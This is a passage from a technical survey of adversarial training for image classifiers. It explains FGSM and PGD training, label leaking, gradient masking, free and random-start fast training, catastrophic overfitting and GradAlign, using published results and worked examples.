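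Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM. It lowers the loss on the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL, instead of raising the loss on the correct class:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).

They also tested iterative attacks, which repeat the one-step attack with a step size of one pixel value and clip the result after each step so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. At ε = 16, these attacks take 20 steps.

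| Attack | Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, true class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 25.9% |
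| Iterative, true class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy under the one-step attack, but it did almost nothing against the iterative attacks. Under the iterative attack on the true class, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one at every budget.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Their transfer experiments were more reassuring. At ε = 16, FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy 56% to 58% of the time, but iterative least-likely-class examples did so only 13% to 15% of the time. An attacker without access to the network's gradients would therefore have trouble using the iterative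 attacks that defeated it.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM itself, it classified adversarial images more accurately than clean ones, with 88.7% accuracy on FGSM images at ε = 8 and 76.6% on clean images. They called this label leaking. A label leaks when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without using that label.

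In logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation encodes the label. It is δ = −εy · sign(w), which is one fixed pattern for the negative class and the reverse of that pattern for the positive class, so the perturbation alone is enough to determine y. FGSM perturbations of a deep network vary more from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believed that they were still simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to infer the label from them. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

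"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" re-examined the maxout network of 2014 and found that it also leaked labels, 79 of the 10,000 in the MNIST test set at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the network's error was still far higher on FGSM examples than on clean digits.

For evaluation, Kurakin and colleagues recommended computing FGSM with the network's predicted label. The prediction depends only on the image and the weights, so the perturbation cannot add information about the true label. For training, they recommended the least likely class or a random class, because the predicted label turned out to be a poor choice. After a shorter training run, they measured accuracy under FGSM with the true label at ε = 8:

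| Label used to make the training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| True class (FGSM) | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| Predicted class | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |

The true and predicted labels presumably agree on most training images, and when they do, the two perturbations are identical. Yet training with the predicted label gave almost no protection, which suggests that most of the 85.3% came from leaked labels.

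*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputed this account. It reported higher accuracy on adversarial examples than on clean ones even when the attack did not use the true label, and it argued that this can happen in any network trained on one-step examples. If so, changing the label is only a partial remedy, and the cause must be partly the shape of the loss.

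### The degenerate solution

One-step training minimises the loss at the FGSM point, which need not be the highest loss in the ball. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible network can make this loss small in two very different ways. It can have a low loss everywhere in the ball, which is true robustness. Or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless point, while high losses remain elsewhere:

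L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max{ L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε }.

A model can minimise the one-step objective either by becoming robust or by making the one-step attack weak, and the objective does not favour the robust solution. Tramèr and colleagues called the second solution a degenerate minimum. It exists because the same weights determine both the loss and the direction of the attack, and it results in gradient masking.

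A loss with a single input is enough to show the problem. Let δ be the perturbation in units of the budget, so that it can range from −1 to 1, and suppose that

L(δ) = 0.5 + 0.3δ + 0.45δ² − δ³.

The slope at δ = 0 is 0.3, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.8. The true loss there is 0.25, lower than the unaltered input's loss of 0.5. The highest loss in the interval is 1.65, at δ = −1. With two classes, a loss above 0.693 means a wrong answer, so the model classifies the FGSM example correctly but misclassifies the example at δ = −1. Training on the FGSM example would do little to correct that error. A loss curve like this can also make accuracy on FGSM examples higher than clean accuracy without label leaking.

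Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the same thing in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. For an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss, compared with only 7% for the adversarially trained version. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two were almost perpendicular. The average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat.

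The perturbations also became weaker against other networks. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the one-step examples made with an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made with an adversarially trained Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to resist strong perturbations, examples made with it would still have fooled ordinary networks as often.

### A random step before the gradient

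If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a random step of size α followed by an FGSM step with the rest of the budget:

1. x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is normally distributed noise;
2. x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(g′), where g′ is the input gradient at x′.

The two steps together never move a pixel by more than ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. In the one-input example with α = 0.5, the random step lands on δ = −0.5 half the time. The slope there is −0.9, so the second step continues to δ = −1 and finds the adversarial example.

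On ImageNet at ε = 16/256, taking a random step before the gradient step raised the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, and that of the ordinary version from 69.6% to 80.0%. Against the adversarially trained network, a random first step was more effective than a gradient one, since two gradient steps alone gave an error of only 58.3%.

An MNIST network trained on these randomised examples classified more than 90% of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 18.0% under a 20-step attack. Researchers revived random-start FGSM training in 2019 and 2020 with more success, but then found that the trained networks' robustness could collapse suddenly.

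### Training on examples from other networks

Another way to expose masking is to make the perturbations with a different network, whose gradients the defence has not affected. This is a black-box attack, which needs no access to the target's weights, whereas a white-box attack uses them. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error of 26.6% on one-step examples made with its own gradients and 36.3% on those made with Inception v4. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so the higher black-box error is a warning sign of masking. It also showed that the network was not safe from attackers without access to its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the 2014 maxout network had already done slightly worse on black-box examples than on white-box ones.

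Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training. They first trained several ordinary networks and froze them. During adversarial training, the perturbations for each batch came from either the network being trained or one of the frozen ones. That network could not weaken the frozen networks' perturbations, so it had to learn to resist them.

| Network | Perturbations used in training | Error on clean images | One-step white-box error | Worst black-box error |
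|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Its own | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Its own and two other networks' | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Its own and three other networks' | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Its own | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Its own and two other networks' | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

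The last column gives the worst result from 20 attacks made with networks that played no part in training. Adding a third frozen network reduced the black-box error very little, so most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and less from the variety of perturbations. Masking also decreased, as the one-step attack on Inception v3 now reached 13% or 18% of the loss that an iterative attack found, up from 7%.

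Ensemble adversarial training did not make networks robust to white-box attacks. Against iterative attacks and the randomised one-step attack, error rates were about the same as after ordinary one-step training. In the opening round of a competition at the NIPS conference in 2017, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences. It classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 97.9% of the clean versions. Tramèr and colleagues released the network after that round, so rivals could attack it directly. Many final entries built on it, and the highest accuracy that any of them kept under its most damaging attack was 53.6%. The overall winner, which used a separate denoising technique, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

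Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error under future black-box attacks. The bound is useful only if those attacks are not much stronger than the ones used in training, and a white-box iterative attack does not meet that condition.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max objective and replaced the one-step attack with a better search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

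1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ from the norm ball.
2. Compute the input gradient g at x + δ.
3. Take a step of size α. For the max norm, add α · sign(g) to δ. For the l_2 norm, add αg/‖g‖₂.
4. Project δ back into the ball. For the max norm, clip each entry to the range from −ε to ε. For the l_2 norm, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if it is longer than ε.
5. Keep the pixels within their allowed range, and return to step 2.

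For any other l_p norm, Roth and colleagues write the step as α times the l_p-FGSM perturbation of unit size. PGD therefore still uses the linear approximation, but only over a short distance at each step. In their tests at different budgets, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, enough to cross the whole ball and still move along its boundary.

The two-pixel network shows the advantage. At ε = 0.4, FGSM stops at a score of −2.0 and misses the lowest score in the square, −2.17. Starting from the original image with α = 0.1, the max-norm version of PGD goes as follows:

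| Step | Image | First hidden unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.4) | On | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.5) | On | −0.3 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.6) | On | −1.2 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.7) | Off | −1.9 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.8) | On | −2.0 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.8) | Off | −2.1 |

Once the first unit switches off, the gradient for the first pixel changes sign and PGD reverses direction. From step 4 it alternates between two points on either side of the kink. A smaller α would bring it closer to −2.17.

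A random start matters when the loss has several local maxima. In the one-input example, small steps from δ = 0 end at δ = 0.5, where the loss is 0.64 and the answer is still correct. Any start below −0.2 leads to the adversarial example at δ = −1. A uniform random start falls in that range 40% of the time, so five independent starts all miss the adversarial example in about 8% of cases.

Mądry and colleagues found that real networks posed less difficulty than this example. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many distinct maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the linear approximation would have predicted that they lower the loss.

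Madry et al. conjectured from their experiments that a network robust to PGD would resist every first-order attack, meaning any attack that relies only on gradients, though they acknowledged that the loss might have much higher isolated maxima that gradient methods seldom reach. Their own MNIST network later provided a partial counterexample. Under an l_2 limit, PGD failed to find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, where the changes are large enough to alter the digit's true label. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, without gradients, found the network much more fragile. In the revised paper, they suggested that the network's first layer was masking the gradient, a problem that can therefore affect PGD as well as FGSM.

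### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

After PGD has found δ, training updates the weights as though δ were fixed. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined by a maximum. Let

φ(θ) = max{ L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε }.

Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists and is continuous in both θ and δ. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

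∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The dependence of δ* on the weights contributes nothing to the gradient, as was the case for the one-step perturbation. If several perturbations attain the maximum, the slope of φ in a direction h is the largest value of hᵀ∇_θ L over those perturbations.

Neural networks violate these conditions because ReLUs and max-pooling units have kinks, where the gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, which training should never hit in practice.

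PGD can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest point in the ball. For this case, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" applies Danskin's theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The weight update then lowers the worst loss in that region, but is not guaranteed to lower the loss elsewhere in the ball. If PGD stops at δ = 0.5 in the one-input example, the update may not reduce the loss of 1.65 at δ = −1.

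A further difficulty arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated that a step against the weight gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss φ. Their proof shows only that φ rises in the direction of that gradient, and it need not fall in the opposite direction. Suppose two perturbations tie and their weight gradients are (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A step along (−1, −1) lowers the first loss at a rate of 2 but raises the second at a rate of 1, so φ rises. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts this objection, which other researchers raised in 2023. They proposed computing several adversarial examples for each input and combining their weight gradients into a better direction. In the example, two-thirds of the first gradient plus one-third of the second gives (0, 1), and a step along (0, −1) lowers both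 losses.

If the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at any maximiser is at least a subgradient of φ, according to the version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Subgradient methods with shrinking steps can reach the minimum even when some steps increase φ. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the case for PGD training rests mainly on experiments. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concluded that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in it.

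### PGD training compared with FGSM training

Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, with a new random start each time an image came up. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network with ε = 8 pixel steps and seven PGD steps of size 2. The table gives its accuracy after each kind of training:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
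| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network misclassified every image under PGD, doing slightly worse than an ordinarily trained network. Its accuracy was higher on FGSM examples than on clean images, as Kurakin and colleagues had seen on ImageNet. The random step, which had exposed the weakness on ImageNet, did not do so here. An evaluator who relied on that test would have reported 95% robust accuracy.

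A narrower version of the network did almost as well after PGD training, with 43.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack. The extra width mattered much more on the training set, where it reduced the average adversarial loss from 1.11 to 0.0218. The wide network had therefore nearly solved the min-max problem for its training images but still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. On MNIST, the smallest networks could not learn from PGD examples and gave every image the same label.

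The larger MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3 with 40 PGD steps, had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. An ordinary network scored 6.4% under FGSM. After PGD training, only three of the 32 filters in the first layer were active. Each multiplied single pixels by a constant and set values below a threshold to zero, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect.

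Tramèr and colleagues showed that this trick can provide much of the robustness without adversarial training. More than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. When they rounded every pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network, its error under an iterative attack was at most 11.4%. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack reduced the accuracy of both this network and the PGD-trained one to 65%. Results on MNIST therefore made robustness look easier than it is for photographs, which cannot be rounded this way.

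Both networks and attacks have improved since 2017, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The gap between 0.0% and 45.8% under the same attack is the important result, and it made PGD training the benchmark for later one-step methods.

### Why one gradient can miss the worst direction

One-step training can go wrong through gradient masking when the loss curves sharply, but Roth and colleagues gave a reason that applies even where the network is perfectly linear. Let J be the network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the scores with respect to the input. One backward pass computes Jᵀu, where u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy, u is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct answer. The l_2 perturbation of a given size that changes the scores most lies along the leading right singular vector of J, and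 Jᵀu generally points in a different direction.

An iterative attack alternates forward and backward passes, and each forward pass updates u. Under the conditions of Roth and colleagues' theorem, this is the power method, the repeated multiplication that virtual adversarial training also uses, so the perturbation turns towards the leading singular vector. A gradient penalty, or training on one-step examples, uses only the first backward pass, so it can reduce the network's sensitivity in the direction that pass gives without reducing it in a direction where the network is more sensitive.

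For example, a three-class network might give the correct class A a probability of 0.9, class B 0.09 and class C 0.01. Raising the first input by 1 raises B's score relative to A's by 1, and raising the second input by 1 raises C's score relative to A's by 5. Neither input has any other effect, and the l_2 budget is 1.

1. At the start, C trails A by 4.50, so moving the second input by the full budget puts C ahead by 0.50. An adversarial example exists.
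2. The input gradient is (0.09 × 1, 0.01 × 5) = (0.09, 0.05), because the loss weights each wrong class by its current probability. The one-step perturbation is (0.87, 0.49). It leaves B 1.43 behind A and C 2.07 behind, so the attack fails.
3. At that point the probabilities of B and C are 0.176 and 0.092, and the gradient is (0.18, 0.46). Spending the whole budget along this direction gives (0.36, 0.93), which puts C ahead of A by 0.17.

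Finding the adversarial example took a second gradient, even though the scores are exactly linear in the inputs. With only two classes, the first gradient would already have pointed in the worst direction, because the loss would depend on a single score difference.

The argument shows that one-step training cannot protect against iterative attacks in general, but it can still do so in particular cases. One-step l_2 training protected Finlay and colleagues' networks against most PGD attacks at a small l_2 distance. Mądry and colleagues also found that when the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar adversarial examples, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

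## 2019 to 2020: cheap training returns and a sudden collapse is found

Training against PGD made networks far more robust than FGSM training had, but it took several times as much computation. With a K-step attack, each batch needs K forward and backward passes to build the perturbations and one more to update the weights. Ordinary training needs one pass in each direction, and FGSM training needs two. Mądry and colleagues used a seven-step attack on CIFAR-10, which needs eight, and their wide residual network took about four days to train on one graphics processor (GPU). Two research groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs for ImageNet. In 2019 and 2020, researchers reached similar robustness with little more computation than ordinary training. The fastest method was FGSM training with a different starting point for the perturbation, although the robustness it produced could vanish within a single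 pass through the training data.

### Free adversarial training

Each attack step in PGD training uses only the pixel gradient from its backward pass, although the same pass can also supply the gradient for the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used both gradients from every pass. Their method trains on the same batch m times in a row:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on x + δ, which gives the weight gradient and the input gradient g.
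2. Update the weights.
3. Add ε · sign(g) to δ and clip each entry to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Return to step 1 until the batch has had m turns, then load the next batch and keep δ.

They also divided the number of epochs (passes through the training data) by m, which kept the number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25, and the network trains on each batch eight times per epoch.

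The procedure resembles an m-step attack, but the weights change between steps, so each step follows the gradient of a slightly older network. The final perturbation from one batch also becomes the starting point for the next, even though the images are unrelated.

| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
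| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

At m = 8, free training matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was more accurate than PGD training on both clean images (62.1% against 59.9%) and attacked ones (25.9% against 22.8%). However, a network that sees one batch many times may forget earlier ones. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by repeating batches without perturbations and found that clean accuracy fell slightly for small m and drastically for large m.

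On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four GPUs and gave 40% accuracy under PGD. The method is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to train robust models, and *SORA* (2026) included it as a baseline for a newer fast method.

### FGSM from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training resists PGD when FGSM training does not, although both take signed steps of size ε. One difference is that free training starts each batch from the leftover perturbation. That perturbation came from other images and has no reason to suit the new ones, so they guessed that any non-zero start would work. Their version of FGSM training handles each batch in four steps:

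1. Set every entry of δ to a random number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient g at x + δ, and add α · sign(g) to δ.
3. Project δ back into the ball by clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights on x + δ, treating δ as fixed.

For ε = 8/255 they recommended α = 10/255. Suppose the gradient for some pixel is positive. In units of 1/255, if the random start is +3, the signed step moves the perturbation to +13 and clipping returns it to +8. A start of −5 ends at +5, and a start of −8 ends at +2. With a uniform random start, the perturbation ends at the limit of +8 in 62.5% of cases and between +2 and +8 in the rest.

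Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Starting perturbation | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, as in plain FGSM | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Uniform random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
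| Uniform random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Uniform random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Tramèr and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples with a random first step, without lasting success. Their two steps were each of size ε/2, so every pixel changed by either 0 or ±ε. Wong and colleagues compared this 2017 recipe with versions that used a uniform random start, training each ten times on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The 2017 recipe had an average robust accuracy of 34.6% and a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed completely. A uniform start raised the average to 72.9%, and a uniform start with a full step of size ε raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

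Gradient masking can also produce high accuracy under PGD, so Wong and colleagues looked for proof that did not depend on an attack. They trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one with PGD and one with random-start FGSM, and checked every image for adversarial examples using mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method. At ε = 0.1, the true robust accuracy was 96.7% after PGD training and 96.8% after FGSM training. The exact calculation took too long at ε = 0.3 and on larger datasets, so the evidence that the method worked on photographs came from attacks.

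### Where the speed came from

Wong and colleagues reported 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training on one consumer GPU, a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. On ImageNet, they reported 43% at ε = 2/255 after 12 hours on a machine with four of these GPUs. Free training had taken about 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet.

Much of the difference came from techniques borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition to train standard networks as fast and as cheaply as possible. A cyclic learning rate, which rises in a straight line to a maximum and then falls back to zero, lets a network converge in tens of epochs rather than hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does many of the calculations with 16-bit numbers, which newer GPUs process much faster. Both techniques also speed up other kinds of adversarial training, as the times needed to reach 45% on CIFAR-10 show:

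| Method | Published recipe, minutes | With the speed-ups, minutes | Epochs with the speed-ups | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 4,966 | 17.5 | 10 | 105 |
| Free, m = 8 | 674 | 17.4 | 80 | 13 |
| Random-start FGSM | none | 6.3 | 15 | 25 |

The time per epoch is nearly proportional to the number of passes. Seven-step PGD, with eight passes, takes 4.1 times as long as FGSM, with two, and FGSM takes 1.9 times as long as free training, with one. Free training loses its speed advantage per epoch because it needs many more epochs.

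Training time fell by a factor of about 780 between the published PGD recipe and the six-minute run. The DAWNBench techniques and a smaller network account for a factor of 284, and the change from PGD to FGSM for only 2.8. The 45% threshold also favours the faster method. When Wong and colleagues trained for longer with the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best FGSM run in the earlier table reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. Random-start FGSM therefore matched the PGD result published in 2017, but not PGD's result with the new recipe.

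On ImageNet, they also trained on small images before larger ones and removed a weight penalty from the network's normalisation layers.

| Training on ImageNet | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| Random-start FGSM | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

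The robust accuracies are close, but the faster-trained networks were 3.5 to 5 points less accurate on clean images. Mixed precision alone would have cut free training to 38.8 hours, but the other techniques did not transfer to it as easily. With the same computation as the FGSM run at ε = 4/255, free training reached 27% to 28% accuracy under PGD, although Wong and colleagues had not tuned the recipe for free training.

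### A collapse within one epoch

In most of the failures that Wong and colleagues saw while testing variants of their method, the network became fairly robust over many epochs, and then its accuracy under PGD dropped to 0% within an epoch or two. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Ordinary overfitting harms performance only on new data, but here PGD accuracy fell to zero on the training images too, because the network had fitted the one-step perturbations rather than the images. Starting the perturbation at zero, using a large step size or certain learning-rate schedules, or training for too many epochs could trigger the collapse. It may explain why earlier researchers, who usually evaluated a network only after training had finished, had concluded that FGSM training did not work.

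Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 that they trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a researcher who measured only FGSM accuracy would have seen an improvement.

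Wong and colleagues proposed testing the network at the end of each epoch with a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images. If accuracy has suddenly dropped, they stop training and keep the previous version of the network. Early stopping preserved 38.9% accuracy under PGD in the zero-start run and 40.4% in the run with α = 16/255. But clean accuracy was only 71% in both, about 15 points lower than in the completed runs, probably because training ended while the learning rate was still high.

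*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found that Frank–Wolfe perturbations become shorter in l_2 as FGSM training collapses, which provides a warning sign that does not require a successful attack. Each step of a Frank–Wolfe attack moves the perturbation part of the way towards the corner of the ball given by the signs of the current gradient. If these signs stay the same between steps, the perturbation ends near a corner and is long, but if they keep changing, the steps move towards different corners and it stays short. In FGSM training at 8/255, the perturbations were long at epoch 15, when robustness peaked, and began to shorten around epoch 23. Two Frank–Wolfe steps were enough to detect the collapse, even though they fooled the network on only 16% of images.

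### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought random starts worked because they made the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so a network could learn to resist only changes of that size. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie further inside the ball than those against a robust one.

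Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by removing the variety from PGD training. They ran the usual ten steps, then set every pixel's change to +ε or −ε before updating the weights. The resulting networks had 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training and zero for FGSM training. So training only on corners of the ball can make a network robust throughout it, as long as the attack finds damaging corners.

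They also showed that a random start only delays the collapse. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255, but at 10/255 random-start training also ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. They attributed the delay to the random start making the average perturbation shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

The calculation treats each pixel separately. Suppose that the gradient is positive:

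1. The random start is uniform between −ε and ε, so after the step the change u is uniform between α − ε and α + ε.
2. Clipping leaves u alone where it is below ε and replaces it with ε where it is above. For α between 0 and 2ε, this happens with probability α/(2ε).
3. The average squared change is therefore (1/(2ε)) · [∫u² du from α − ε to ε, plus αε²], which equals ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).
4. A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. Over d pixels, the average l_2 length is at most √d times the square root of this expression, and very close to that value when d is large.

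At α = 1.25ε the square root is 0.888ε. With ε = 8/255, this is 7.1/255 per pixel, and the l_2 length on CIFAR-10 falls from 1.74 for plain FGSM to 1.54. The leading Taylor error grows with the square of this length, so the error falls by about a fifth. At α = 2ε the square root is ε, the same as for plain FGSM, which is consistent with the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw with α = 16/255.

The published proof treats the random start as uniform even after the sign of the gradient is known, which is right only if the sign does not depend on the start. If the gradient in every pixel had the same sign as the random start, then at α = 1.25ε every pixel would end at the limit and the perturbation would be as long as FGSM's. The independence assumption should be roughly true while the loss is nearly linear, which is the case for most of training.

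A better test of the explanation is to shorten the perturbation without randomness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran FGSM training from a zero start with a step of 7/255, stopped each run early and attacked the networks at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD averaged 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for random-start training and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. Randomness itself therefore seems to contribute almost nothing. The drawback of a shorter step is that the network never trains on perturbations as large as those it has to withstand.

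Results from other datasets fit the length argument less well. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, random-start training collapsed at 8/255, just as plain FGSM training did. On ImageNet, neither method collapsed at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after about three epochs and ended with 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while plain FGSM training, which uses longer perturbations, reached 20.6%. The length argument implies the opposite. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this result may be due to chance.

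### One filter can cause the collapse

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient points the same way throughout the ball, even if its length varies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at x and the gradient at a random point x + η in the ball. It is 1 when the directions agree and near 0 when they are almost perpendicular. When their ResNet-18 collapsed, its gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time.

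They then reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with a single convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters. They trained it with FGSM at ε = 10/255, and the collapse came around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. Such a filter barely responds to smooth parts of an image but strongly amplifies fine noise. The filter's weights kept growing afterwards, while those of the other filters did not. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

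The ReLU after the filter explains the damage. On a clean image, most of the filter's outputs were slightly negative, so few units were active. A little noise pushed nearly half of the outputs above zero. The input gradient is a sum over the active units, so the gradient at x + η had little in common with the gradient at x. Suppose 100 image patches have equal weight, two units are active before the noise and 50 after it, and only one is active both times. The cosine between the two gradients is then 1/√(2 × 50), or 0.1.

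Newly initialised networks, by contrast, have high gradient alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that for a one-layer convolutional network with random weights and very many filters and patches, it is at least 0.5, and close to 1 when ε is small. In their untrained ResNet-18, it was 0.85. FGSM is therefore an effective attack when training starts and fails only later, once the weights have changed. However, they could not identify particular filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

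### GradAlign

If the collapse comes from gradients that turn, a penalty on turning should prevent it. GradAlign, the penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, draws a random η from the ball for each image and adds

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

to the FGSM training loss. The coefficient λ sets its strength. The penalty ignores the lengths of the gradients. If they are (3, −4) and (6, −8), it is zero, and if they are (3, −4) and (4, 3), it is λ. The penalty requires double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

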